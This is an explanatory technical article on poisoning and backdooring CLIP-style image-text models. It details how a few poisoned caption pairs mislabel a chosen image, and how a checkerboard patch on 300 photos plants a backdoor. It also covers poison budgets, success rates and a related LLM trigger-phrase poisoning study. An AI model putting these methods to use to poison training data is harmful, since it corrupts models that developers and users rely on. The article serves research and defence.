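# How few poisoned image-text pairs it takes to misdirect or backdoor a CLIP-style model

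## What CLIP learns from image-caption pairs, and what a poison budget measures

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a method for training a computer vision model on pictures and their accompanying text, rather than on pictures that people have sorted into categories by hand. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), with a model trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. OpenAI never released that dataset, and groups that train their own CLIP-style models mostly use public substitutes. The LAION datasets are the most common of these, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

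Software gathers the images and captions for such a collection and discards the obvious rubbish, but nobody reads through the result. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, which describes how the company built one of the smaller datasets, presents the absence of human annotators as an advantage because it lets the process scale. Without human review, however, someone who controls a web page may be able to get a pair they chose into the training data. A pair placed there by an attacker is called a poisoned pair, and the number of poisoned pairs an attack uses is its poison budget.

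### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model has two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two embeddings, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training should give each image a high similarity to its own caption and a low similarity to other captions.

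It does this one batch at a time. From a batch of N pairs the model computes all N × N similarities between images and captions. N of them belong to true pairs and the rest to accidental combinations. Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ for the temperature, a learned number that sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss, in the form that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write out, is then

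$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption i, among all images in the batch.

Take a batch of three, with invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

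| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a boy playing basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Basketball photo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For the dog photo the first fraction is e³/(e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.84. The bicycle photo gets 0.91. The basketball photo gets only 0.42, because it is as close to the dog caption as to its own. The columns give 0.67, 0.91 and 0.67. The loss is the average of the six negative logarithms, 0.34. Assigning equal probability to every option would give log 3, about 1.10. The training step then adjusts both networks to lower the loss, and much of the adjustment moves the basketball photo towards its own caption and away from the dog caption.

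If a photo of a cat replaces the basketball photo and the caption stays the same, the cat's similarities to the three captions might be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. The probability of the basketball caption, which is still labelled correct, then drops to 0.04, and that term of the loss rises from 0.86 to 3.17. The training step pulls the cat photo towards the basketball caption harder than it pulled the original photo. The loss is computed the same way for a false caption as for a true one that the model hasn't learned yet.

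Captions often don't match their images even when nobody has tampered with them. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced CC12M, a dataset built from web pages. When two annotators rated 100 of its captions, they judged that only 76.6% fitted their images well. CLIP-style training still works, presumably because accidental errors don't consistently teach the same wrong association, as an attacker's do.

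Poisoning CLIP poses a difficulty that ordinary mislabelling does not. A classifier's labels are fixed, so training can fit a mislabelled image only by changing how the network treats the image. CLIP also learns the caption's embedding. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that training can therefore lower the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's. If that happens, the image's embedding stays roughly where it was and the attack fails.

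### From embeddings to labels

A trained CLIP model produces embeddings rather than labels. To get labels through zero-shot classification, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog", and runs the descriptions through the text encoder. A new image gets the label whose description embedding is closest to the image's embedding. For ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 classes, OpenAI used 80 phrasings per class and averaged their embeddings.

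A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled images, and trains a simple classifier on those embeddings. Carlini and Terzis trained theirs on 50,000 ImageNet images.

In both uses, the attacker can affect the result only through the embedding, but the task differs. To fool a zero-shot classifier, the poisoned image's embedding must be closer to that of the attacker's class description than to that of any other. To fool a linear probe, it must be on the wrong side of boundaries that the probe learned from clean images, which the attacker neither chose nor saw.

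### One chosen image, or any image with a patch

Carlini and Terzis tested two attacks. Targeted misclassification makes the model give one particular image a label the attacker chose. Each poisoned pair combines that image with a caption that names the label. A patch-trigger backdoor makes the model give the attacker's label to any image that carries a small added pattern, in their case a checkerboard square. The poisoned pairs for this attack combine many different images, each with the square pasted on, with captions that name the label. In both cases the model otherwise behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

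The headline budgets come from a dataset of roughly 3 million pairs:

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Patch-trigger backdoor | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model outputs the attacker's label. A trial can be a whole training run or a single test image, so success rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

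One would expect a backdoor to need more poisoned pairs than targeted misclassification, though a hundredfold gap looks large. Targeted misclassification only requires the model to memorise an image, because the image at test time is the one from training. A backdoor has to work on images the model has never seen. The model could fit 300 patched photos by memorising each one from its own content, such as a kitchen or a horse, but the patch would then have no effect on a new photo. The attack works only if the model learns to respond to the patch itself, which is the one visual feature the 300 photos share.

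Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of memorisation in *Captured by Captions*. They measured how much closer an image and its caption sit in a model that trained on the pair than in a model that trained without it. The pairs they measured in one model included 4,500 with correct captions and 500 with wrong ones. The correct pairs scored 0.440 on average and the wrong ones 0.586, so the model had memorised the wrong ones more strongly. Two details complicate this result for an attacker. The main experiments ran for 100 passes over a small dataset, so the model saw each pair far more often than in typical CLIP training. The text encoder also contributed more to the memorisation than the image encoder did, which is less useful to an attacker who wants the model to misread an image.

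The same gap appeared before CLIP existed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recognition model with about 600,000 training images. Five poisoned images, all slightly noisy copies of one photo, were enough to make the model misidentify that photo and close variants of it. The researchers needed 57 to make it misidentify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, and 115 when the trigger was a cartoon blended faintly into the image. They gave the same reason, that a pattern has to work on a wider range of inputs than a single photo does. The pattern attacks took roughly ten or twenty times as many poisoned images as the single-photo attack, compared with a hundred times for CLIP. The success rates also differ, so neither ratio should be treated as a constant.

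### Count, rate and presentations

"Three pairs" and "0.0001%" describe the same attack, but they imply different budgets for a larger dataset. With 400 million pairs, three poisoned pairs might still be enough if the count matters, but the attacker would need 400 if the rate matters. Huang and colleagues define the poisoning rate as M/(M + N), for M poisoned and N clean pairs. With budgets this small, including M in the denominator makes no practical difference.

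The datasets in this literature span two orders of magnitude in size. CC3M and CC12M come from alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image, and CC12M is larger mainly because its makers loosened the filters. *RedCaps* (2021) draws on Reddit posts. YFCC15M is the 15-million-pair subset of a Flickr collection that OpenAI also used in its CLIP experiments. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) used an existing CLIP model to filter the pairs in *LAION-400M*.

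| Dataset | Pairs | 0.0001% of it | 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3,318,333 | 3 | 332 |
| CC12M | 12,423,374 | 12 | 1,242 |
| RedCaps | about 12 million | 12 | 1,200 |
| YFCC15M | about 15 million | 15 | 1,500 |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | 400 | 40,000 |

These sizes are nominal. Google distributes CC3M as a list of image links, and the copy that Wang and colleagues drew on contained 2.91 million pairs, probably because some of the links had died.

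A third measure is the number of presentations, meaning the total number of times the model processes poisoned pairs during training. Training usually makes several passes, or epochs, over the dataset, so the number of presentations is the count of poisoned pairs multiplied by the number of epochs. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, so their three pairs produced 90 presentations and their 300 patched pairs produced 9,000.

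When so few pairs are poisoned, most training batches contain only clean data. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the expected number of poisoned pairs in a batch is 1,024 × 0.0001, or about 0.1, so roughly one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. With three poisoned pairs in 3 million, the figure is about one batch in a thousand. An epoch then has about 2,900 batches, of which at most three contain poisoned pairs.

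At the same poisoning rate, a larger batch contains more poisoned pairs. OpenAI trained CLIP with batches of 32,768, so a rate of 0.01% puts about three in each. The contrastive loss pushes each image away from the captions of the other pairs in its batch, so two poisoned pairs that name the same label would counteract each other a little. The loss formula implies this effect but not its size.

The cleanest attempt so far to separate these measures used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones, and planted a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest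 model and 0.00016% for the largest. So the count mattered and the rate hardly did. In a smaller set of experiments, they also varied the amount of poison per batch and found that attacks with more poison in each batch needed more poisoned samples in total. They guess that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, in which case 90 presentations spread over 90 batches would be more effective than 90 in one. These results don't settle the question for CLIP, which has a different loss and is usually trained on the same data many times, but they are a good reason to distinguish the count from the rate.

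### What attackers needed before

By early 2021, the customary poison budget for supervised image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures, was about 1% of the training data. Carlini (2021) notes in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that researchers had used that budget for more than ten years. His own attack reduced it to 0.1% for semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and guesses labels for a much larger unlabelled set. He inserted a series of unlabelled images that blended gradually from a correctly labelled picture into the target, which led the model to give the target that picture's label, wrongly. On a dataset of CLIP's size, 1% would be four million pairs and 0.1% would be 400,000.

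Three pairs in 3 million is one ten-thousandth of the 1% rate, but this comparison overstates the newer attack's advantage. Carlini and Terzis give the 1% as an average for clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps a correct label so that a human reviewer would pass it. That is a much harder constraint than being free to write false captions. Even clean-label attacks did not always need 1%. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), one of the two works that Carlini and Terzis cite for the figure, needed about 50 poisoned images when the victim trained the whole network, and a single one when the victim only adapted an existing network. The other, *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), poisoned 0.5% of its data, about 650 images, and its victims learned from images without labels. *Witches'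 Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) had already achieved targeted misclassification on ImageNet with 0.1%.

The fairer comparison is with Chen and colleagues, who could label their poisoned images as they liked. They used five images in 600,000, or 0.0008%, and also 57, or just under 0.01%, with which they reported success above 90%. The three pairs used against CLIP are close in number to the five images, but at about an eighth of the rate. The 300 patched pairs are several times as many as the 57 images, at about the same rate. Carlini and Terzis say that their attacks needed no new technical ideas. The larger change was in who could carry them out. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on a company's data collection team, whereas anyone who can post an image with a caption can contribute pairs to a dataset scraped from the web.

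## Three pairs in three million: making the model mislabel one chosen image

To make a model mislabel a particular photo, Carlini and Terzis put that photo into the training data several times, each time with a different caption that names the wrong label. Their running example of a label is "basketball". If the photo shows a cat, one poisoned pair might join it to "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball" and another to a sentence about a dunk. They write the set of poisoned pairs as

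$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x',c) : c\in\text{caption set}\}$$

where x′ is the target image and the caption set contains the captions that name the attacker's label. The victim then trains on these pairs mixed in with the clean data. Each caption produces one pair, so the number of captions fixes the poison budget. The headline attack used three.

### Where the captions come from

The cruder way to build a caption set is to search the training data for captions that contain the label. A search for "basketball" returns suitable captions, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", but also some like "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which is about a hoop. Carlini and Terzis found that the attack still works, because most of the captions fit the label.

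The attacker can instead copy the 80 phrasings that OpenAI wrote for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball". A small attack uses some of them, and an attack with more than 80 pairs repeats them.

Copying the phrasings gives the attacker an advantage in a zero-shot test. The classifier represents "basketball" as the average of those same 80 embeddings, so the poisoned pairs pull the image towards the point that the classifier compares it with. Carlini and Terzis acknowledge that this method assumes extra knowledge. The phrasings are public, but a victim who wrote different class descriptions would reduce the advantage. They don't say which caption set produced the headline result, but they stopped using the phrasings for the backdoor attack in order to assume less, which suggests that at least some of the targeted attacks relied on them.

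Both ways of writing the attacker's captions became standard. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) each propose a defence and describe both methods.

### Why the captions vary

Carlini and Terzis vary the captions so that training moves the image's embedding rather than the captions' embeddings. With three pairs, the model can fit the poison by moving three caption embeddings or just one image embedding. They concede that the model could still learn to move every caption embedding, but argue that moving the image embedding is simpler.

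Training also seems to move the image more than the captions. In each epoch, the poisoned pairs pull the image three times and each caption once. A caption copied from the training data remains paired with its original photo, and that clean pair pulls the caption back towards its proper place. In the CC3M experiments, the target image had no true caption to pull it back, because it came from the validation set, which the model doesn't train on.

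Variety probably also helps the image end up in the right place. Suppose that training moves the image's embedding to the average of its captions' embeddings, and that any two texts about basketball, including the classifier's own description, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With m captions, the image's similarity to the classifier's description is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+0.5\,(m-1)}{m}}}$$

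This gives 0.50 for one caption, 0.61 for three, 0.68 for 15 and never more than 0.71. One caption pulls the image partly towards basketball and partly towards whatever else the sentence mentions, such as a hoop or a rural home. Across several captions, these extras partly cancel and the shared subject remains. The 0.5 is invented, and real training won't place the image exactly at the average. Still, the formula shows how three captions could have more than half the effect of unlimited captions.

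Carlini and Terzis's linear-probe results support their argument indirectly, though they don't report the direct test, which would compare varied captions with one repeated caption. For targeted misclassification, the attack fooled a linear probe if and only if it fooled the zero-shot classifier. If the poison had mostly moved the captions' embeddings, zero-shot classification might have failed, but the probe, which doesn't use the text encoder, would still have labelled the photo as before. Since the two failed together, the image's embedding must have moved.

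The text encoder is a real alternative, however. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's finished CLIP model for ten more epochs on a smaller dataset, to which they had added 125 poisoned pairs (0.08% of the data) that matched captions about sheep with photos of aeroplanes. Compared with a model given the same extra training on clean data, the poisoned model's image embeddings had changed more than its text embeddings.

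They then repeated the attack with one encoder frozen, so only the other could learn. To measure success, they ranked all the test images by similarity to each new caption about sheep and noted the position of the highest-ranked aeroplane, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Encoders free to learn | Average position of the highest-ranked aeroplane |
|---|---|
| Neither (the original model) | 47.9 |
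| Text encoder only | 3.5 |
| Image encoder only | 3.0 |
| Both | 2.2 |

The attack could work almost entirely through changes to either encoder. This doesn't refute Carlini and Terzis, because Yang and colleagues used many captions and many images, so neither encoder could learn the poisoned association more easily than the other. But it does show that a model can learn the association through its text encoder when nothing discourages it. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports when it states that a diverse caption set "ensures" that the poison affects the image encoder.

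The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who doesn't care whether the image or the caption goes wrong. Carlini and Terzis attacked the image encoder because most earlier work concerned images, and they confirm that attacks on the text encoder also work.

### The experiment

Carlini and Terzis trained their models from scratch on CC3M and YFCC15M, using a ResNet-50 image encoder and a Transformer text encoder. They trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024 pairs. Their open-source copy of CLIP had higher accuracy on CC3M than OpenAI reported, so the attack didn't succeed merely because the model was badly trained. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

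For each attack they picked a random image from CC3M's validation set and a random ImageNet class as the wrong label, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Some combinations are presumably easier than others. A photo of a cat should be easier to mislabel as a "lynx" than as a "basketball", because cats and lynxes are more alike. Yang and colleagues saw such differences when they tried every combination of 20 classes in their retrieval attack. Most combinations worked well, but attacks that steered captions towards photos of people were weaker, apparently because people also appear in many photos that the dataset files under other classes. Choosing at random averages over easy and hard cases, so an attacker with one particular image and label in mind might do much better or worse.

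The attack success rate is the share of poisoned models that give the target image exactly the attacker's label. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure it, poisoning several images in each. This saved a lot of computing time, since they estimate that the 96 models in their backdoor tests took roughly 10,000 GPU hours, or about 100 per model.

"Three pairs" counts only the poison for one target image. Because targets shared models, a model that mislabelled a photo after three pairs had also trained on poisoned pairs for other photos. Poison therefore made up more than 0.0001% of the training data, though Carlini and Terzis don't state how much more. This probably made little difference to the result, since the other pairs showed different images and mostly named different labels.

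With three poisoned pairs in CC3M, the zero-shot classifier gave the chosen image the attacker's label in 40% of trials. With 15 poisoned pairs in YFCC15M, it did so in 20% of trials. Choosing at random among 1,000 classes would produce that label in 0.1% of trials.

These figures apply only to an image that the attacker chose in advance and put in the training data, but later papers have sometimes attached them to the wrong attack. *Backdooring Self Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini and Terzis for the statement that one millionth of the data can be enough to make a model misclassify a "backdoored test input". In Carlini and Terzis's work, one millionth was the figure for the single chosen image, and the backdoor took a hundred times as much.

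The attack's success rate rises with the number of poisoned pairs, and three isn't a threshold. Carlini and Terzis plot success for 1 to 512 poisoned pairs on a logarithmic scale, with separate curves for zero-shot classification on CC3M, a linear probe on CC3M and zero-shot classification on YFCC15M. Their text gives values for only two points, the 40% and the 20%. *How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* (2021), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, describes the zero-shot curve as rising quickly over the first handful of pairs, although that version counted successes more generously. With three pairs, the attack still fails more often than it works. Succeeding nine times in ten would take more pairs, though a single pair might be enough to succeed one time in ten.

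### Is the larger dataset harder to poison?

Carlini and Terzis write that poisoning a YFCC15M model "isn't much harder" than poisoning a CC3M model, although its dataset is five times as large. Their example, the 20% result, doesn't fit the remark very well.

| | CC3M | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs for the target image | 3 | 15 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Presentations over 30 epochs | 90 | 450 |
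| Average gap between presentations | about 1,000 batches | about 1,000 batches |
| Attack success rate (zero-shot) | 40% | 20% |

The attack on YFCC15M succeeded half as often as the one on CC3M, even though it used the same poisoning rate and five times as many pairs, so neither the rate nor the count alone determines success. Forgetting between presentations doesn't obviously explain the difference, because both models saw the target image about once every 1,000 batches. Fifteen pairs on CC3M would presumably have succeeded more than 40% of the time, so the gap between the datasets would be even wider with equal counts.

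YFCC15M appears to have been much harder to poison than CC3M, but its size may not be the reason. CC3M's captions are cleaned-up alt-text, while YFCC15M's come from Flickr. Both experiments took their target images from CC3M's validation set, so the targets resembled the rest of the training data more closely in the CC3M experiment. The word for a given ImageNet class may also be common in one dataset and rare in the other. Any of these differences could make it easier or harder to make the model mislabel an image. The attack can also work on a much larger dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that the same kind of attack worked for 60% of its targets on LAION-400M, with 1,000 poisoned pairs for each.

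The difference might also be due to chance. Forty per cent of 32 models is 12.8 and 20% is 6.4, so Carlini and Terzis either rounded the figures or ran a different number of trials. If each dataset had 32 trials, with 13 successes on CC3M and 6 on YFCC15M, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 26% to 58% and 9% to 35%, which overlap. If the attack were equally effective on both datasets, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). That is weak evidence of a difference, but it is also weak evidence against one, because a test on samples this small would miss a true gap between 40% and 20% more often than it would detect it. Detecting such a gap four times in five would take about 80 trials on each dataset.

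The real number of trials could be higher or lower than 32. If each model contained two target images with the same budget, there would be 64 trials per dataset, and chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. That calculation assumes that two images in the same model are independent, which they may not be. "32 models total" might also mean 32 for both datasets together, leaving fewer for each. Carlini and Terzis don't give the number of images per model, so we can't tell from what they published whether the gap is significant.

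The 40% success rate may also average over relatively few images. *How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* describes the experiments as repeating the same poisoned inputs in model after model. If so, the 32 models show how much the outcome varies between training runs, but they cover few images. The 40% could mean that every image has a 40% chance of being mislabeled. It could equally mean that two images in five are mislabeled nearly every time and the rest almost never. An attacker targeting a single photo would have very different chances of success in these two cases.

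### From two pairs and 60% to three pairs and 40%

The first version of the paper, from June 2021, reported 60% success with only two poisoned pairs. Most people now cite the more modest figures in the version that Carlini and Terzis presented in 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

| | June 2021 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs in CC3M | 2 | 3 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.00007% | 0.0001% |
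| An attack succeeds if the attacker's label is | among the top five | first |
| Attack success rate (zero-shot) | 60% | 40% |

The main change was in how successful attacks were counted. The first version counted a success whenever the attacker's label was among the five class descriptions closest to the image, while the final version requires it to be the closest. Researchers often report top-five accuracy on ImageNet because a photo can show several things and only one of them is the official answer. The rule is lenient when applied to an attack. Suppose the five descriptions closest to the cat photo are, in order, "tabby", "Egyptian cat", "lynx", "basketball" and "tiger cat". The top-five rule counts this as a success for an attacker whose label is "basketball", even though the classifier answers "tabby" and anyone using it would notice nothing wrong.

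*How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* reports that with two poisoned pairs the model "misclassifies the targeted image 60% of the time". That figure is how often the attacker's label reached the model's top five predictions, which is easy to miss because the paper explains it only later.

The two headline results are compatible, since every label that comes first is also in the top five. Together they give a rough estimate of how much the stricter rule lowers the success rate. Two pairs shouldn't work better than three, so if the final version had tested two pairs, at most about 40% of its attacks should have succeeded, compared with 60% in the first version. That would mean the attacker's label came between second and fifth in at least a third of the first version's successes. The estimate assumes that the two sets of experiments were otherwise alike, and it is uncertain because the results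 come from a small number of models.

The gap between the two ways of counting can be much larger. In another attack, Yang and colleagues tried to make captions about sheep retrieve one particular photo of an aeroplane. Here a trial was a single test caption, and all the captions went through the same model. The photo came first for 32% of the captions and in the top five for 93%. On a second dataset, COCO, they tried to make captions about boats retrieve a photo of a dog. It came first for 1.6% of the captions and in the top five for 47%, so the attack looks like a failure under one rule and a fair success under the other. A top-five place matters here because these attacks targeted image search, where a user sees several results, but it wouldn't matter for a classifier that outputs one label.

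The June 2021 version used a second measure, the mean rank of the attacker's label. This is the label's position when the classes are sorted from closest to the image to most distant, averaged over the trials. Mean rank has the advantage of registering partial progress. An attack that lifts the label from 500th place to 6th has clearly moved the image closer to that label, but it scores zero on both the top-one and top-five counts.

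Very different attacks can have the same mean rank. An attack that puts the label first in 20 of 32 models and 300th in the other 12 has a mean rank of about 113. So does an attack that puts the label 113th every time, though it never changes the classifier's answer. In the COCO experiment, the dog photo's mean rank was about 154 for randomly chosen captions and about 13 for the boat captions after poisoning, yet the attack put the photo first less than 2% of the time. Carlini and Terzis left mean rank out of the targeted results in the final version of their paper and reported how often the model output the attacker's label.

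## Three hundred patched images in three million: planting a backdoor

The backdoor attack differs from the single-image attack in one respect, according to Carlini and Terzis. Instead of pairing the same photo with many captions, they used a different photo for each poisoned pair and pasted the same small patch onto all of them. With a budget of m pairs, the set of poisoned pairs becomes

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(p_1,c_1),\,(p_2,c_2),\,\ldots,\,(p_m,c_m)\}$$

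where each p<sub>i</sub> is a different photo from the training data with the patch added, and each c<sub>i</sub> comes from the caption set. The patch is a checkerboard 16 pixels square. The images are 224 pixels square, so it covers about 0.5% of each one. It was always in the upper left corner, both in training and in testing.

If the attacker's label is "basketball", one poisoned pair might combine a patched photo of a kitchen with a caption about a dunk, and another a patched photo of a horse with a caption about a hoop. With 300 such pairs, the model processes each patched photo only 30 times during training but processes the patch 9,000 times.

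The definition also helps the attacker because, taken literally, it adds patched copies to the dataset and leaves the originals in place. The model then trains on the kitchen photo with its true caption and on the same photo, plus a patch, with a caption about basketball. It can't fit both pairs by memorising the kitchen, because the two images differ only in the patch. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a way of removing backdoors, instead patched images already in the dataset and replaced their captions, so its models never trained on both versions of an image.

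The backdoor attack took its captions only from the training data, not from the zero-shot classifier's 80 phrasings, so its success rate isn't strictly comparable with the single-image attack's.

### Thirty-two new models for every budget

Carlini and Terzis could test several single-image attacks in one model, and in the June 2021 version of the paper they put ten in each. They write that a model can contain only one backdoor. That is too strong as a general claim, since Huang and colleagues later planted three different triggers in the same model, but it is a sensible rule when measuring how many patched images a backdoor needs. Two backdoors that used the same patch with different labels would contradict each other, and two similar patches might help or hinder each other. Each number of patched images also needs its own model, because a model trained on 300 can't show what 150 would have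 done.

Each budget therefore needed 32 models of its own. With three budgets, and about 12 hours of training per model on a machine with eight GPUs, the cost was

$$3\times 32\times 12\times 8 = 9{,}216\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

which Carlini and Terzis round to 10,000. The product printed in their paper omits the eight GPUs and comes to only 1,152. That is the number of hours a single eight-GPU machine would need, or 48 days without a break. The corrected total works out at 96 GPU-hours per model, in line with their separate estimate of roughly 100.

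Training one model on YFCC15M took about 600 GPU-hours. Training 32 of them for a single poisoning budget would have taken 19,200 GPU-hours, about twice as many as the whole CC3M experiment. This is presumably why "Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" measures the backdoor's success rate only on CC3M, although it tests the single-image attack on both datasets.

### The result at 300 images, and a misplaced zero

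When 300 images in CC3M carried the patch, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the zero-shot classifier gave the attacker's label in 50% of trials. Carlini and Terzis report the backdoor success rates for the other two budgets only on a graph.

The text and the graph give different figures for the smallest number of poisoned images. The text gives the three poisoning rates as 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, and 0.0005% of 3 million pairs is 15 images. But the graph starts at 150 images, and its caption gives the range as 150 to 1,500. Since 150 in 3 million is 0.005%, the text almost certainly has one zero too many.

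| Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Rate printed in the text | Attack success rate (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.005% | 0.0005% | on the graph only |
| 300 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 0.05% | below 80%, as *BadCLIP* reads the results |

The error is easy to miss, and it matters for estimating the fewest images a backdoor needs. A reader who relied on the text would conclude that Carlini and Terzis had tried a backdoor with 15 images, only five times as many as the single-image attack used. The smallest number for which they measured a success rate was 150.

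The figure for 1,500 images comes from *BadCLIP* (2023), which introduces a different kind of attack and mentions the earlier result for comparison. If that figure is right, using five times as many poisoned images raised the success rate by less than 30 percentage points. If the attack succeeded in 25 of 32 models with 1,500 images and in 16 of 32 with 300, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the larger number of images probably worked better. But even 1,500 images didn't make the attack reliable in these experiments.

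### Half of what?

A 50% success rate could mean that the backdoor worked in half of the models or on half of the patched photos. Carlini and Terzis say they followed the same protocol as for the single-image attack, where they counted the share of models that gave the target image the attacker's label. But a backdoor has no target image, because any photo with the patch can trigger it. They don't say how many patched photos they showed each model, or how they counted a model that mislabelled only some of them.

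*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* interprets Carlini and Terzis's 50% success rate as the share of models in which the backdoor worked, but its own experiments measured the share of patched photos that a single model mislabelled. If each of Carlini and Terzis's models counts once, 50% means 16 successes in 32 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with 300 patched images runs from about 34% to 66%.

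Alternatively, they may have tested many photos on each model and averaged the results. In that case, 50% could mean that 16 models nearly always gave the attacker's label and 16 almost never did, or that all 32 gave it for half of the photos. The difference matters to an attacker, who usually gets only one training run. In the first case, the outcome depends on luck during training, and a model in which the backdoor failed is safe from nearly every patched photo. In the second, every model has an unreliable backdoor.

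The uncertainty would also depend on how much the models varied. If each model always succeeded or always failed, the interval would still be about 34% to 66%, because there would be only 32 independent outcomes. If the models' success rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval would shrink to about 47% to 53%. The graph has a shaded band of one standard deviation, but Carlini and Terzis don't say whether it describes variation between models, between photos or in the average.

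More models would help under either reading, but halving the width of an interval takes four times as many trials. A single budget would need 128 models and about 12,300 GPU-hours, more than Carlini and Terzis used for all three budgets.

The choice of label may also have affected the average. For the single-image attack they picked a random ImageNet class each time, and they presumably did the same here, since they followed the same protocol. The 1,000 classes range from everyday objects to obscure dog breeds, so an attacker who takes captions from the training data could find hundreds for one label and hardly any for another. Huang and colleagues always used "banana", partly because the word is frequent in CC3M, and their patch attack succeeded 100% of the time at the same poisoning rate.

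### A backdoor that a linear probe may not share

In the attacks on single images, the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe always failed together. With the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis found that the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the linear probe was not. They don't explain the difference and leave it to future work.

The zero-shot classifier and the linear probe receive the same embedding of the patched photo, so the difference must come from how they use it. Zero-shot classification compares images with text, and poisoning acts directly on that comparison. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a successful backdoor as one that makes a patched image far more similar to the attacker's caption than the original image is to its own caption. A linear probe uses no captions, and nothing in the poisoned pairs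 requires the embedding of a patched kitchen photo to resemble that of a real basketball photo.

A little algebra shows how the two can disagree. Split the embedding of a patched photo into v, the embedding that the photo would have without the patch, and d, the shift that the patch causes. If t is the embedding of the description "a photo of a basketball", then the zero-shot score for that label, ignoring the rescaling in cosine similarity, is

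$$t\cdot(v+d)=t\cdot v+t\cdot d$$

Training on the poisoned pairs makes t·d large. Suppose a cat photo scores 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "basketball". If the patch raises the basketball score by 0.3, to 0.4, and doesn't change the cat score, the classifier labels the photo "basketball".

The probe's score for basketball is w·v + w·d plus a constant, where w is the set of weights the probe learned from clean, unpatched photos. If those photos hardly vary along the direction of d, training would have given the probe little or no weight in that direction. Then w·d is close to zero, and the probe still outputs "cat".

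Some evidence suggests that patched images do move in such a direction. When Huang and colleagues examined the embeddings in a model with a patch backdoor, the poisoned images formed a tight cluster far from the clean ones, so they had not landed among real photos of the attacker's label. CLIP's training also allows an image to be close to a caption without being close to the photos that the caption describes. *Intra-Modal Proxy Learning for Zero-Shot Visual Categorization with CLIP* (2023) points out that the contrastive loss mainly ranks the right caption above the wrong ones and doesn't mix images and texts into one region. A class name's embedding can therefore be a poor guide to where images of that class lie, even in a clean model.

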